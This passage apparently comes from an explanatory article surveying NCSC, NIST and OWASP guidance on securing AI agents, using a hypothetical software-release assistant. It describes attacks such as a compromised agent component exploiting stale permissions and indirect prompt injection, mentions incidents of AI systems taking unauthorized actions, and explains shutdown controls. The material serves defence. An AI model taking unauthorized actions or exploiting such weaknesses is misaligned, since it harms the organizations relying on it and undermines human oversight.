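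- **Checking each call.** Programs should check permissions every time, because an attacker can exploit an old decision that no longer holds. In one of the agencies' examples, a support agent keeps using permissions from when it started, after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

The agencies also want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out an assistant that can release software to customers, even with approval. But the same guidance describes human approval for high-impact actions, so the agencies don't seem to expect every organization to follow the strict version. They also warn that existing lists of attacks concentrate on language models and may miss some specific to agents.

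In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice, which it expects to replace with formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organizations should model the threats to an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services before choosing controls, as in the procedure above. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, adds that they should write down "red lines" the agent must not cross and consider services it can reach indirectly. For the release assistant, one red line might be never releasing code that no person has reviewed.

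The NCSC wrote this advice after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions, and it covers agents that misread their instructions as well as agents under attack. The pair method does not cover misread instructions, because every pair starts with an outsider's text. For example, the release assistant could publish the wrong version through a misunderstanding. Approval for `deploy` might catch that too, but a developer who looked only at pairs would not have planned for it.

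The NCSC also goes further than the seventh step, warning that ending an agent's own process may not be enough to stop it. The organization should be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well. For the release assistant, the company should also cancel the deploy credential, in case someone has already copied it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, has run early experiments on testing agents for indirect prompt injection. In January 2026, NIST was still asking companies and researchers how they measure and improve agent security (NIST, 2026), so it did not yet have a settled method to offer developers.

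OWASP's category of hidden context exposure comes closest, of all this guidance, to assuming that the schemas are public. But OWASP's rankings should not replace a company's own estimate of likelihood. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP kept prompt injection in first place in 2026 although it had found few recorded incidents. The ranking may still be right, but it doesn't measure how often someone will try to hijack the company's release assistant.
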